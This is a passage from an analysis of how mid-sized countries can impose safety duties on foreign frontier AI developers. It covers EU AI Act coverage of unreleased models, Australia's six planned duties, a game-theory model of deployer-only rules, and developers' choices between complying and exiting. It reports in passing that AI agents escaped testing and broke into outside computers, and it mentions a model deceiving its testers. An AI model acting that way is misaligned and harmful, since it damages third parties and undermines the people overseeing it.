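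South Korea requires foreign AI companies to appoint a local representative if they have no address or office in the country and pass one of several size tests, such as an average of a million daily users there. The representative submits the results of the company's safety work to the science ministry, asks the ministry whether a product counts as "high-impact", and supports the safety measures that such products need. If the representative breaks the law while doing this, the law treats the breach as the company's own. The fine for failing to appoint a representative is at most 30 million won (roughly $20,000), far less than a frontier developer would spend on a single court case.

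A representative solves the problem of delivery and gives a regulator someone local to receive orders for documents held abroad. It doesn't bring the developer's money, engineers or weights into the country. A developer could also refuse to appoint one, which would leave the regulator with no local recipient.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

The EU and South Korea are unusual in having general laws that impose duties on model developers. Schwab and colleagues searched the laws, guidelines, strategies and bills of the twenty middle powers they studied for rules on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Five researchers did the search in June and July 2026, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and checked each entry against the original text. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction.

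They coded the rules provision by provision, so that one strict article in a long and mostly advisory document would not make the whole document look strict. When a complete search found nothing on a subject, they recorded a "confirmed absence", so that readers could tell a country without a rule from one that nobody had checked. They recorded 382 provisions from 101 documents and 205 confirmed absences.

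Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18. The gap is clearest in evaluation, where only six of the 136 provisions on testing models or verifying claims about them are binding, and most of the 136 let organisations assess themselves. Schwab and colleagues write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but later count Article 30 of South Korea's Act as one. Article 30 only calls for companies to make an effort to get high-impact AI certified before they offer it, so the abstract's claim holds for firm duties to test.

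South Korea requires developers to assess risk only if their model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, is state of the art and poses a severe risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls under the EU's rules for systemic risk but not under South Korea's. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so the Korean requirement would not cover them either.

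The study is better evidence of which laws legislators have written for AI than of all the laws a government could use. It includes a general law only if the text addresses harms specific to this kind of AI, which leaves out rules like Australia's on privacy and computer crime. Schwab and colleagues also based their four categories partly on the EU AI Act, and they accept that this helps the EU score well. Neither limit changes the main finding that, in most cases, a middle power will have to pass a new law if it wants a foreign developer to test its models.

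### Models that are never sold

OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), published on the American legal site Lawfare, starts from this finding and argues that the EU AI Act may cover models that a company never releases. If the Act does not cover them, a developer could keep its most dangerous model in-house and have no obligations to the EU for it.

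The Act's text also supports the view that it does not cover models before their release. Its duties for models depend on placing them on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. In *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), published on the Chinese business site Huxiu, Zhang Ying calls this a structural gap, because the models that got out of control were still in internal testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have taken a similar view of the exemption since the AI Office began asking about the break-ins.

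*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a paper from Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, makes the most detailed case that the Act covers internal use. The argument relies on the difference between models and systems. To do useful work inside a company, a model needs tools, memory and access to the company's code, and once engineers have added these it is part of an AI system. The Act covers a system when its provider puts it "into service", which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, a company that never sells a model can still have the full duties of a provider.

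This argument has two problems. First, EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them, a rule that Pistillo applies to a different recital. A developer could say that Article 2 covers models only when they are marketed, although it also covers systems that are put into service, and that a recital can't add to the list. Second, Recital 97 removes the duties when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this exception only in a footnote, although it may decide many cases. The European Commission likewise treats internal use as covered when it is essential to such a product or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes much of the code for the next commercial model might qualify as essential, but one that a few researchers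 use for experiments probably wouldn't.

#### How far the research exemption goes

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because a recital treats product-oriented research separately. A broad reading could cover almost anything an AI company does. Pistillo draws the distinction from the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year and puts product development in a different category. By analogy, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour would be exempt, but a model that helps improve the training of the company's next product would not. Pistillo accepts that scale is an imperfect guide, since some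 scientific research, such as the Large Hadron Collider, is very large.

This narrow reading is persuasive for a model that hundreds of engineers use every day. It is less useful for an accident during a test, because Article 2(8) has no "sole purpose" condition, and Pistillo agrees that it exempts work done before a company first deploys a model internally. For the Hugging Face break-in, much depends on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the model for ordinary work at the time of the test. If they were, OpenAI could hardly argue that the test came before the model went into service. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape does not fit that definition well.

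Models that the developer later sells are easier to regulate, because EU rules can apply to a company that plans to sell a model in Europe even before the launch. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's guide to the rules, *Generally Speaking* (2025). A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen long before release.

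#### The connection to Europe

Even if internal use counts, it has to take place "in the Union", and Pistillo considers it unclear what that requires. A developer probably meets the condition if it gives the model to its engineers in Dublin, but probably doesn't if it restricts the model to staff in San Francisco. The output clause might apply if the San Francisco office sends the model's research results to colleagues in Dublin who use them. The clause fits a break-in poorly, because if an agent enters a company's servers in France, someone in the EU has suffered harm, but nobody there has used the agent's output in any ordinary sense.

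The Act is probably best read as covering some internal deployment but not most testing of models that a company has neither released nor put to use. That would leave the EU with the least power in the situation that caused the July incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the AI Office's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic raises this question, and the investigation may force the Commission to choose a reading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that they don't bind providers and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

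Countries that are still drafting their laws can avoid the dispute. California's Senate Bill 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and Huxiu reports that an Illinois law lists development as one of its triggers. Those states can rely on the developer's presence. A middle power without that connection could instead apply its safety duties to any company that sells a model in its market, and have them cover the whole company, including the models it keeps for itself. A developer could then avoid these duties only by selling no models there.

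## Which duties can a country realistically place on a foreign developer?

When a country makes safety rules a condition of selling in its market, the proposed duties range from publishing a document to getting a government's permission before each release. A strict duty can achieve less than a mild one if the regulator can't tell whether the developer is complying.

Four questions help to compare the main options. Can officials check compliance from their own territory? Does the developer have to change its models or practices, or only write something down? Does another government already demand the same thing, so that complying in one more country adds little burden? What happens if the developer refuses? The table lists the duties roughly from lightest to heaviest.

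| Duty | Visible from the regulating country? | What the developer must do | Similar rules elsewhere | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and test results | Yes, though not whether they are accurate | Run tests and write documents | California; the EU, mainly for its own regulator | Everyone can see that the documents are missing |
| Report incidents within a fixed time | Only if the incident leaves traces in the country or someone else reveals it | Monitor its systems and report | EU, California | The regulator may never find out |
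| Keep security controls | No | Change how it stores models and runs tests | EU | The regulator probably learns of it after a breach |
| Allow independent evaluation | Partly, because anyone can test a model on sale | Give access to evaluators | EU, in part | The refusal is obvious, but officials can test only the public version |
| Obtain approval before release | Yes | Wait, and change the model if told to | China, for public chatbots | Selling becomes illegal, and the regulator has to fine or block the developer |
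| Pay for harm | The harm usually is, but its cause may not be | Nothing in advance | EU, for defective products | A court can rule without it, but the victim has to find something to seize |

### Documents and incident reports

A safety framework describes which dangers a company tests for, which results would make it hold back a model, and how it protects its systems. California's Senate Bill 53 already requires large developers to publish one, so a second government can ask for the same document at almost no cost to the company. A regulator in Canberra can check that the framework exists but can't check whether the engineers in San Francisco follow it.

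Published claims can still give the regulator something to enforce. Australian consumer law bans misleading statements in business. If a developer says it tests every model for a certain danger and doesn't, a regulator may find it easier to prove that the statement was false than that the model was unsafe. Test results are more useful than general promises because outsiders can repeat some of the tests on the model the company sells.

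It is less clear whether incident reporting is a realistic duty. It costs little and other governments already require it, but it depends on companies disclosing what they might prefer to hide. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach roughly three months after it happened. The duty is easier to enforce when an incident affects computers in the regulating country, because the victim's records may show when the intrusion happened and so whether the report was late. If an agent escapes only into the developer's own network, all the evidence is abroad.

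If the deadline runs from when a developer learns of an incident, a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time than one that monitors them well. The law therefore needs to require monitoring too.

A country could ask for copies of the reports that developers send to EU or California regulators, but it would then miss incidents those laws don't cover. California's reporting duty didn't cover the Hugging Face hack, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that similar incidents could go unreported under the EU's duty unless regulators interpret it in light of its purpose. A middle power could add its own reporting trigger, such as any unauthorised entry by a developer's AI agent into a computer on its territory. That would cover the Medicare breach without a debate about whether it was serious enough to report.

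### Security controls and outside testing

Security controls include limits on which staff can copy a model's weights, to prevent theft, and test environments with no route to the internet, to keep the model from harming outsiders during testing. Better controls might have prevented the July break-ins, but security is the duty that a foreign regulator is least able to check. The regulator can ask for a certificate from an outside auditor, as business customers of cloud companies often do, but it then has to trust an auditor that the developer chose and paid.

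Independent evaluation is more promising if the law specifies what evaluators can access. A government's own testers can already test a closed model by buying access to it. They need the developer's help to test a model before release, to test a version without its usual refusals (which indicates what someone who defeated the safeguards could do), or to read the records of what an agent did during earlier tests. A duty to allow this is much lighter than a duty to pass a test, because the developer doesn't have to change anything unless the evaluators find a problem and another rule requires it to act.

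Even Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models, does not legally require developers to provide access to them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British regulation. The institute has therefore had to rely on companies' cooperation. A legal duty to provide access would not give a smaller country better testers, but it would make refusal illegal, and officials would notice a refusal immediately.

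### Approval and liability

A regulator can easily see whether a company has released a model without permission. The *Australian Financial Review* commentary *AI regulation in Australia must compel information from artificial intelligence companies* (April 2026) called for Australian regulators to vet frontier models before release. The author complained that companies in San Francisco were deciding who got access to powerful models, and when.

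Requiring approval before release is probably too much for most middle powers to attempt alone. The regulator would need enough experts to judge each new model and each large update within weeks. Local businesses would wait while their competitors abroad used the model. A refusal would also stop only local sales. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) describes the model that entered the Australian health portal as a prototype still in training, so a rule about releases wouldn't have applied to it.

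A lighter rule would require developers to file their test results some weeks before launch but would not give the regulator a veto. The Commons committee lists the lack of safety evidence before release and the lack of power to stop a model as separate gaps, and a country could fill the first without the second. Officials would at least have time to warn hospitals and banks about a model's new ability.

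Liability rules don't need a specialist regulator, because injured people bring the claims themselves. Other countries can copy the EU's new directive on defective products. But a victim may need the developer's records to show that its model caused the harm, and a court order against a company with no local assets may have little effect.

A country can use liability law more effectively in disputes between developers and local businesses. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the firms that deploy their models, and that these firms are often less powerful and worse placed to prevent harm. A parliament could void contract terms that shift liability this way. If a developer sued a local hospital under such a term in a local court, the judge would dismiss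 the claim, leaving nothing to enforce abroad. The law would help less if the contract sent disputes to a court in California. It would also protect the hospital without compensating the patient.

### Australia's path to six duties

In a little over two years, Australia has moved from broad guardrails to almost no new rules and then to duties aimed at frontier developers. In September 2024, the Australian Government's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, including risk management, testing, record-keeping and human oversight. According to Chambers' *Australian Government takes the next step to legislate AI in Australia*, the government also proposed applying them to all general-purpose models, because such models have so many possible uses, and asked the public whether that went too far. The plan would have covered foreign developers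 of much less capable chatbots as well as OpenAI.

Business groups argued that existing law already covered much of what new rules would address, and that such rules could discourage investment. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended in August 2025 that ministers pause the guardrails until they had looked for gaps in existing law. Before the 2025 election, by contrast, the AI safety charity Good Ancestors had helped organise an open letter calling for an AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory guardrails.

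In December 2025 the government said it would set up the institute in early 2026 but shelved the guardrails. *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan* (Johnson, 2025) describes shelving the guardrails as giving business what it wanted. MLex (2025) reports that ministers said established laws would remain the basis for dealing with AI risks and promised A$29.9 million to establish the institute. The institute would advise existing regulators but could not give orders to developers.

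In a speech on 15 July 2026, summarised in Gadens' *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, promised a "clear, consistent and mandatory" framework. The official release, *AI in Australia's interests*, by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, was mostly about large data centres, which would have to pay for new power supplies and their full share of connection costs. It also promised strong protection for artists but listed no safety duties for frontier developers. A middle power can regulate data centres more easily than foreign developers because the centres stand on its land and need its electricity.

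On 20 July, the Australian government listed its priorities for consumers, including a digital duty of care that would legally require AI companies to design their products to prevent foreseeable harm (Baker McKenzie, *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy*, 2026). In September, a consultation paper proposed safety conditions for frontier AI training, including incident reporting (Neely, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, 2026). If those conditions apply only to training in Australia, a developer that trains its models in Texas could ignore them.

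The plan that Albanese announced on 10 November, after a rapid review of the Medicare breach, applies to the companies themselves. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that it would cover all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, and that a new regulator would enforce it. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) sets out the six duties. Companies would have to:

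- keep security controls throughout development and deployment;
- manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluations;
- report incidents quickly;
- publish safety and security frameworks;
- comply with updated standards as the technology changes.

The list of six duties leaves out approval before release and liability to victims, the two heaviest duties in the table. Separately, the review asked the government to examine a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" harm. Under such an offence, a prosecutor might not have to prove that a company meant its agent to break in. Proving that intent is the main obstacle under Australia's present computer crime law.

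From the start, Australia could enforce the duty to publish frameworks, which frontier developers already write for California. The reporting duty should work for intrusions into Australian computers but much less well for accidents overseas. Evaluation depends on whether the law gives the institute access to unreleased models or only to products it could buy anyway. Australian officials have no direct way to check security controls in an American laboratory.

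The duty to manage serious risks is the only one of the six that might directly force a developer to change a model. It resembles the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, so companies that sell in Europe should already be doing much of the work. Whether they do it well enough is a matter of judgement, and without evaluation results a regulator would struggle to show that they don't. The burden of the sixth duty will depend on what future standards contain. This duty saves parliament from amending the law every year, but developers can't know what they are agreeing to.

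Ministers have yet to settle much of this. They expect to legislate the wider AI standards, including the six duties, in early 2027, but EconoTimes notes that they have set no date for introducing the law. They have promised significant penalties without giving an amount, and have published no estimate of compliance costs. They still have to define a frontier company and decide what counts as operating in Australia. The scope of incident reporting is also unclear. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) describes a duty to report cybersecurity incidents, while *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) refers to significant incidents in general. A duty limited to cybersecurity incidents might not cover a model that deceived its testers without breaching any system.

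OpenAI said it would work with the government on the legislation. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, supported the standards but argued that the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, So reports. She wanted Australia to attract the computers that train models and saw its copyright rules as the main barrier. Training in Australia would put some of a developer's machines and staff within the regulator's physical reach, so her argument makes sense for security controls, but it's too strong for published frameworks, which a regulator can read from anywhere. Trying to attract training also gives developers something to bargain with. Anthropic has warned that its planned investments depend on clarity about copyright and its legal obligations, according to Computer Weekly.

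### Regulating local deployers instead

Australia could avoid most of these difficulties by regulating the Australian banks, hospitals and software firms that use foreign developers' models, rather than the developers. Most middle powers have done roughly this. One objection is that these firms can't repair faults that come from training. Another is that developers may respond by doing less themselves.

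Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study this second problem. Their paper has since appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. In the simplest version, one developer builds a general model and one deployer adapts it into a product. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the deployer or both.
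2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The developer raises the model's safety from zero to a level β₀, or drops out.
4. The deployer raises it further to β₁, the safety of the finished product, or drops out.

Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is rβ₁, where r is the price of each unit of safety. The developer receives a share δ of it. Each firm's costs rise with the square of what it adds, which means that each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. Their profits are:

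- developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²
- deployer: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Suppose that r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the firms share the revenue equally. Each firm then earns half the product's safety level, minus the square of its own contribution. Without regulation, each firm earns the most by contributing 0.25, so the product's safety level is 0.50.

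Now suppose the regulator requires only the deployer to bring the product's safety to at least 0.49. The developer knows the product will reach 0.49 without its help, so it adds nothing. The deployer has to do all the safety work and barely makes a profit, and the product is slightly less safe than it was with no law. The table shows this case and two stricter rules.

| Rule | Developer adds | Deployer adds | Product safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
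|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| Deployer must reach 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and deployer 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is tiny, but other weak rules do more damage. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety, and one just above 0.375 lowers it by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer prefers to keep contributing and the rule changes nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on the deployer lowers safety however the firms divide the revenue, unless one takes all of it. The range of harmful rules is wider when the developer gets a larger share, which is plausible when a small software firm buys from OpenAI. In an example with three deployers, who also invest in performance,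 a rule on deployers alone made two of the three products less safe.

A deployer-only rule can't lower safety if it demands at least as much as the firms would have provided without it. In the third row of the table, the rule doubles the product's safety, but the deployer's profit falls to zero and the developer's more than doubles. A middle power that adopts such a rule therefore has its own companies pay for extra safety that increases a foreign developer's profit.

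A rule that binds both firms produces the same safety and leaves both better off than they would be without one. They wouldn't choose this outcome on their own, because if the developer contributed 0.50, the deployer would earn the most by adding only 0.25, and the developer's profit would be 0.125, less than it started with. The law helps because each firm can count on the other to contribute its share.

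These results depend on strong assumptions. The model reduces safety to one number and assumes the deployer can make up for anything the developer leaves out, but a real hospital can't retrain an AI model that deceives its users. Laufer does not claim to have measured the effect of any actual law. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, he compares the mechanism to a food supplier relaxing its quality checks because restaurants have to inspect every ingredient.

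The mechanism is probably weak for a single small country. OpenAI sells much the same model everywhere, so it is unlikely to cut its safety work because of a rule for Australian hospitals. The danger grows if many countries regulate only deployers because each finds them easier to reach.

The case for binding both the developer and the deployer also assumes strict penalties for either one that breaks the rule. If a foreign developer can ignore its duty without penalty, the law in effect binds only the deployer. A country could reduce this risk by allowing its banks and hospitals to buy frontier models only from developers that publish a framework, report incidents and accept evaluation. The regulator would enforce the rule against local buyers, and developers would have to meet the conditions to keep those customers. A single hospital can't negotiate such terms with OpenAI, but a law could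 make every large customer in the country ask for them at once. The law would not affect a developer with no customers in the country, even though its agents can still break into computers there.

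## When would a foreign developer comply, and when would it leave the market?

A developer with customers in the regulating country can obey a safety rule, ignore it or stop selling there. If it cares only about money, two comparisons predict its choice:

- It would rather comply than leave if V > C.
- It would rather comply than ignore the rule if C < p × L.

V is the profit the developer would lose each year by leaving. C is the yearly cost of complying, beyond what it already does for other governments or for its own reasons. The chance that the regulator catches a breach and acts on it is p, and L is what the developer then loses. L includes only the profit on sales that the country can stop and the fines it can collect, which may be much smaller than the fines it imposes.

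The developer complies if both conditions hold. If complying costs too much, it may still stay in the market and ignore the rule, because that could be cheaper. It leaves only when C and p × L are both larger than V.

C also includes the cost of setting a precedent. If the developer complies with one country's rule, other countries may copy it, and the developer will have to comply there too. A company may therefore resist a rule even when complying in the country that wrote it would cost almost nothing.

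V differs from the profit in the company's accounts. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to a headline on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's revenue surged 1,127% year over year in Q3 2026* (2026), but it would still lose money by leaving a large market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts its purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, and Anthropic would owe that money whether or not it sold anything in Australia. Leaving would save only the cost of serving Australians. When chips are scarce, though, the company could use the freed chips to serve customers elsewhere, which makes V smaller.

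### A small country and a market the size of the EU

Anthropic's revenue of about $81 billion a year is a recent rate scaled up to twelve months. Its actual revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, according to the research firm Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, as Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026) reports from the company's prospectus. The example below rounds annual revenue to $80 billion. Everything else in it is an assumption, apart from the EU's maximum fine:

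- The small country provides 1% of revenue and the EU 15%.
- Half of the revenue from a market is profit that the developer would lose by leaving.
- Either regulator can stop half of the developer's local sales for a year.
- The small country can collect $20 million in fines. The EU can collect its maximum for these models, which Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU* gives as 3% of worldwide turnover, or $2.4 billion here.
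- A duty to report incidents costs $5 million a year, and the regulator catches one breach in ten.
- A second duty makes the developer hold back each major release for a month, everywhere in the world. It has three such releases a year, each would raise revenue by 10%, and the regulator always notices a breach.

A 10% rise in revenue is worth $8 billion a year, or about $667 million a month, and half of that is profit. Three one-month delays under the second duty therefore cost about $1 billion in profit.

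| Market and duty | V | C | p × L | Best choice for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country, reporting | $400 million | $5 million | $22 million | Comply |
| Small country, worldwide delay | $400 million | $1 billion | $220 million | Ignore the rule |
| EU, reporting | $6 billion | $5 million | $540 million | Comply |
| EU, worldwide delay | $6 billion | $1 billion | $5.4 billion | Comply |

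OpenAI's annualised revenue was about to pass $40 billion in August, according to Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026). With that figure and the same assumptions, most of the amounts fall by about half, but all four choices stay the same.

In the second row, no penalty could make the developer comply, because leaving would lose it $400 million while the delay would cost it $1 billion. If the country found a way to collect more than $200 million in fines, a developer that had been ignoring the rule would leave rather than comply. On these assumptions, a market has to provide at least 2.5% of the developer's revenue before accepting a worldwide delay is worth it to stay there.

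The small country could get a local delay much more easily. Holding back three releases for a month in that country alone would cost the developer about $10 million, well below the expected penalty. Officials would have a month to test each model and warn hospitals before it went on sale locally. But people in other countries would already have the model, including anyone who wanted to use it against those hospitals. The EU would face a similar problem if its rule allowed a local delay, because that would cost the developer $150 million instead of $1 billion.

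Complying with the small country's reporting rule could become more expensive than ignoring it if other countries copied the rule. If ten more countries did so, each with its own forms and deadlines at $2 million a year, the total cost of complying would rise to $25 million, and ignoring the rule would be slightly cheaper. If all ten accepted the same report, at an extra $200,000 each, the total would be only $7 million. The cost of a worldwide delay depends largely on whether the waiting periods overlap. Ten more governments would add almost nothing if they all used the same month. If five more each required a separate month, the cost would rise to $6 billion, which is more than the expected penalty in the EU.

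The weakest assumption is probably the share of sales that a regulator can stop. Eastmoney reports that about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, which have staff and buildings in many countries, so stopping half of sales is at least plausible for business customers. Regulators may also hesitate to stop sales. *An export-control order in June exposed the real problem*, a post on LessWrong, puts the EU's spending on American technology at an estimated €264 billion a year and argues that governments this dependent on the companies struggle to enforce rules against them. A country that stopped sales would take tools away from its own banks and hospitals. If the developer doubts that the country would stop sales, p is small even when everyone knows about the breach.

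A developer also has reasons to stay beyond a single year's profit. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion in October 2026. A company growing that fast has good reason to tolerate a rule that costs more than this year's local profit, especially if leaving would hand its customers to a rival. Semafor notes that cost-conscious customers were already turning to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. A public dispute with a small regulator could also harm a developer's reputation and worry customers in larger markets, even if the regulator never collected any money. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that governments' actions and attitudes towards the company could cost it revenue and harm its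 reputation.

### The Brussels effect

A small country may not need to force a developer to do anything if a larger market has already done so. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies apply the EU's rules worldwide. They do this when the European market is too valuable to leave and making a separate version for other markets would cost more than following the EU's stricter rules everywhere.

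Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish this "de facto" effect on companies from a "de jure" effect, in which other governments copy the EU's law. While the AI Act was still a proposal, they tentatively predicted that parts of it would have both effects. They thought the de facto effect was particularly likely for large American technology companies with "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software.

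Governments have been slow to copy the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed AI laws modelled on the EU's, but that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad better fits a rival theory, in which the EU's approach is one of several and regulators learn from each other. This should only somewhat reassure a developer that worries about precedent, because Australia's six planned duties overlap a good deal with the EU's rules for the most capable models, and a developer would care more about one such law than about several vague ones.

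#### Can a developer split compliance by country?

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that companies can comply with AI rules in one market at a time, which they couldn't easily do with the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (summarised in Schwab et al.). The GDPR made companies rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, after which they had no reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the risk assessments and disclosures that come with it, giving Europeans the full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Running two levels of paperwork is cheap because the developer has already built the model, which is the expensive part.

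Schwab and colleagues also summarise the opposite argument, which M. V. Iradukunda of the ILINA Program made in October 2025. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show compliance with the Act. Iradukunda argued that the code becomes the worldwide standard for the companies that sign it, because its safety measures apply to the model itself and customising a model for each market would cost too much.

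The two disagree less than it seems, because Christoph makes an exception for frontier models. He accepts that rules to reduce their risks may eventually require changes to the models themselves, and adds that the EU could influence developers this way only if it specified its requirements early enough. If a requirement comes after training has finished, the developer will probably add a filter around the model instead of changing the model.

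Whether a developer can comply in Europe alone depends on the duty. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that safety measures under the code can include filtering and cleaning the training data. If a developer removed detailed material on nerve agents only from the model it sells in Europe, it would have to train a separate model for other markets, which could add roughly $140 million in chip rental. It would normally train just one, unless the filtering made the model much worse at ordinary chemistry and customers elsewhere would pay for the difference. Security is even harder to limit to Europe, because a thief could copy the same weights from a less secure server in Texas.

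Safeguards that work outside the model are easier to vary by country. A developer can make the program that checks users' requests stricter for people who connect from Europe, though users can disguise their location. It can also send incident reports only to Brussels. Other countries can therefore benefit from Europe's rules on training and security without passing any law, but they have to ask for documents, reports and test results themselves.

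Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, suggests that the AI Office require a standard summary of each evaluation. It would list the version tested, the evaluators' level of access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use the summary to decide whether the testing was good enough, without repeating it. If the AI Office accepts reports in any form, each country will design its own template and developers will have to prepare several packages. A standard summary would lower both C and the cost of precedent. Christoph concedes that countries hoping to build their own AI industries may prefer separate systems, even expensive ones, because they want to train local evaluators.

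It's hard to tell how much the EU has changed what frontier developers do. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety and security measures in the code's third draft with what leading companies already did or had voluntarily promised. Where the two overlap, complying requires little change from a developer, so its compliance is poor evidence of a Brussels effect. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos is hard to interpret for the same reason. According to Mondaq, it resembles the staged access and user vetting that the EU's guidance suggests, but Anthropic could also have restricted a powerful model for its own reasons.

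Small developers seem to pay much less attention to the Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face and found 1,394 that referred to the Act, about one in 3,000. Of these, 1,128 had only short statements, mostly about who was responsible for complying. The search covered only English text, a publisher can meet a duty without naming the law, and many of the models fall outside the Act's main duties. Still, the result is roughly what the second inequality predicts for developers whom a regulator will almost certainly never contact.

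### Delays, refusals and withdrawals

Companies have often held AI products back from Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's data protection regulator said in June that Google had not given it enough information about privacy, and Google launched Bard in the EU in July. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay the EU release of Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, because of a competition law. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy in 2023 after a privacy dispute and restored it within about a month.

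These cases fit the calculation behind a local delay, since the companies kept selling elsewhere while they dealt with the European rules and then returned to Europe. The cases are weaker evidence about safety rules for frontier AI, because the disputes concerned privacy and competition, and nobody asked the companies to hold a product back worldwide. Companies also stagger launches for other reasons, such as translation or a shortage of chips, and blaming a regulator can put pressure on it.

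Meta went further with some of its open-weight models. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which can process images as well as text, from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. When it released the first of them that September, the licence barred companies based in the EU and people living there from using them. Europeans could still use the text-only versions. Meta's decision shows that a developer may give up part of a large market over legal uncertainty. But a licence can't keep weights out of a country once copies are circulating. It mostly deters law-abiding companies, so Europe could lose many of the benefits of such a model and still face much of the risk that criminals will misuse it.

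In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out that the Act still binds companies that don't sign. Meta gave up one way of showing compliance and stayed in the market. The law firm Slaughter and May gave some support to Meta's complaint about uncertainty, writing in September 2026 that many of the issues most important to developers remained unclear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did sign, so at least three frontier developers judged that the code was worth the burden.

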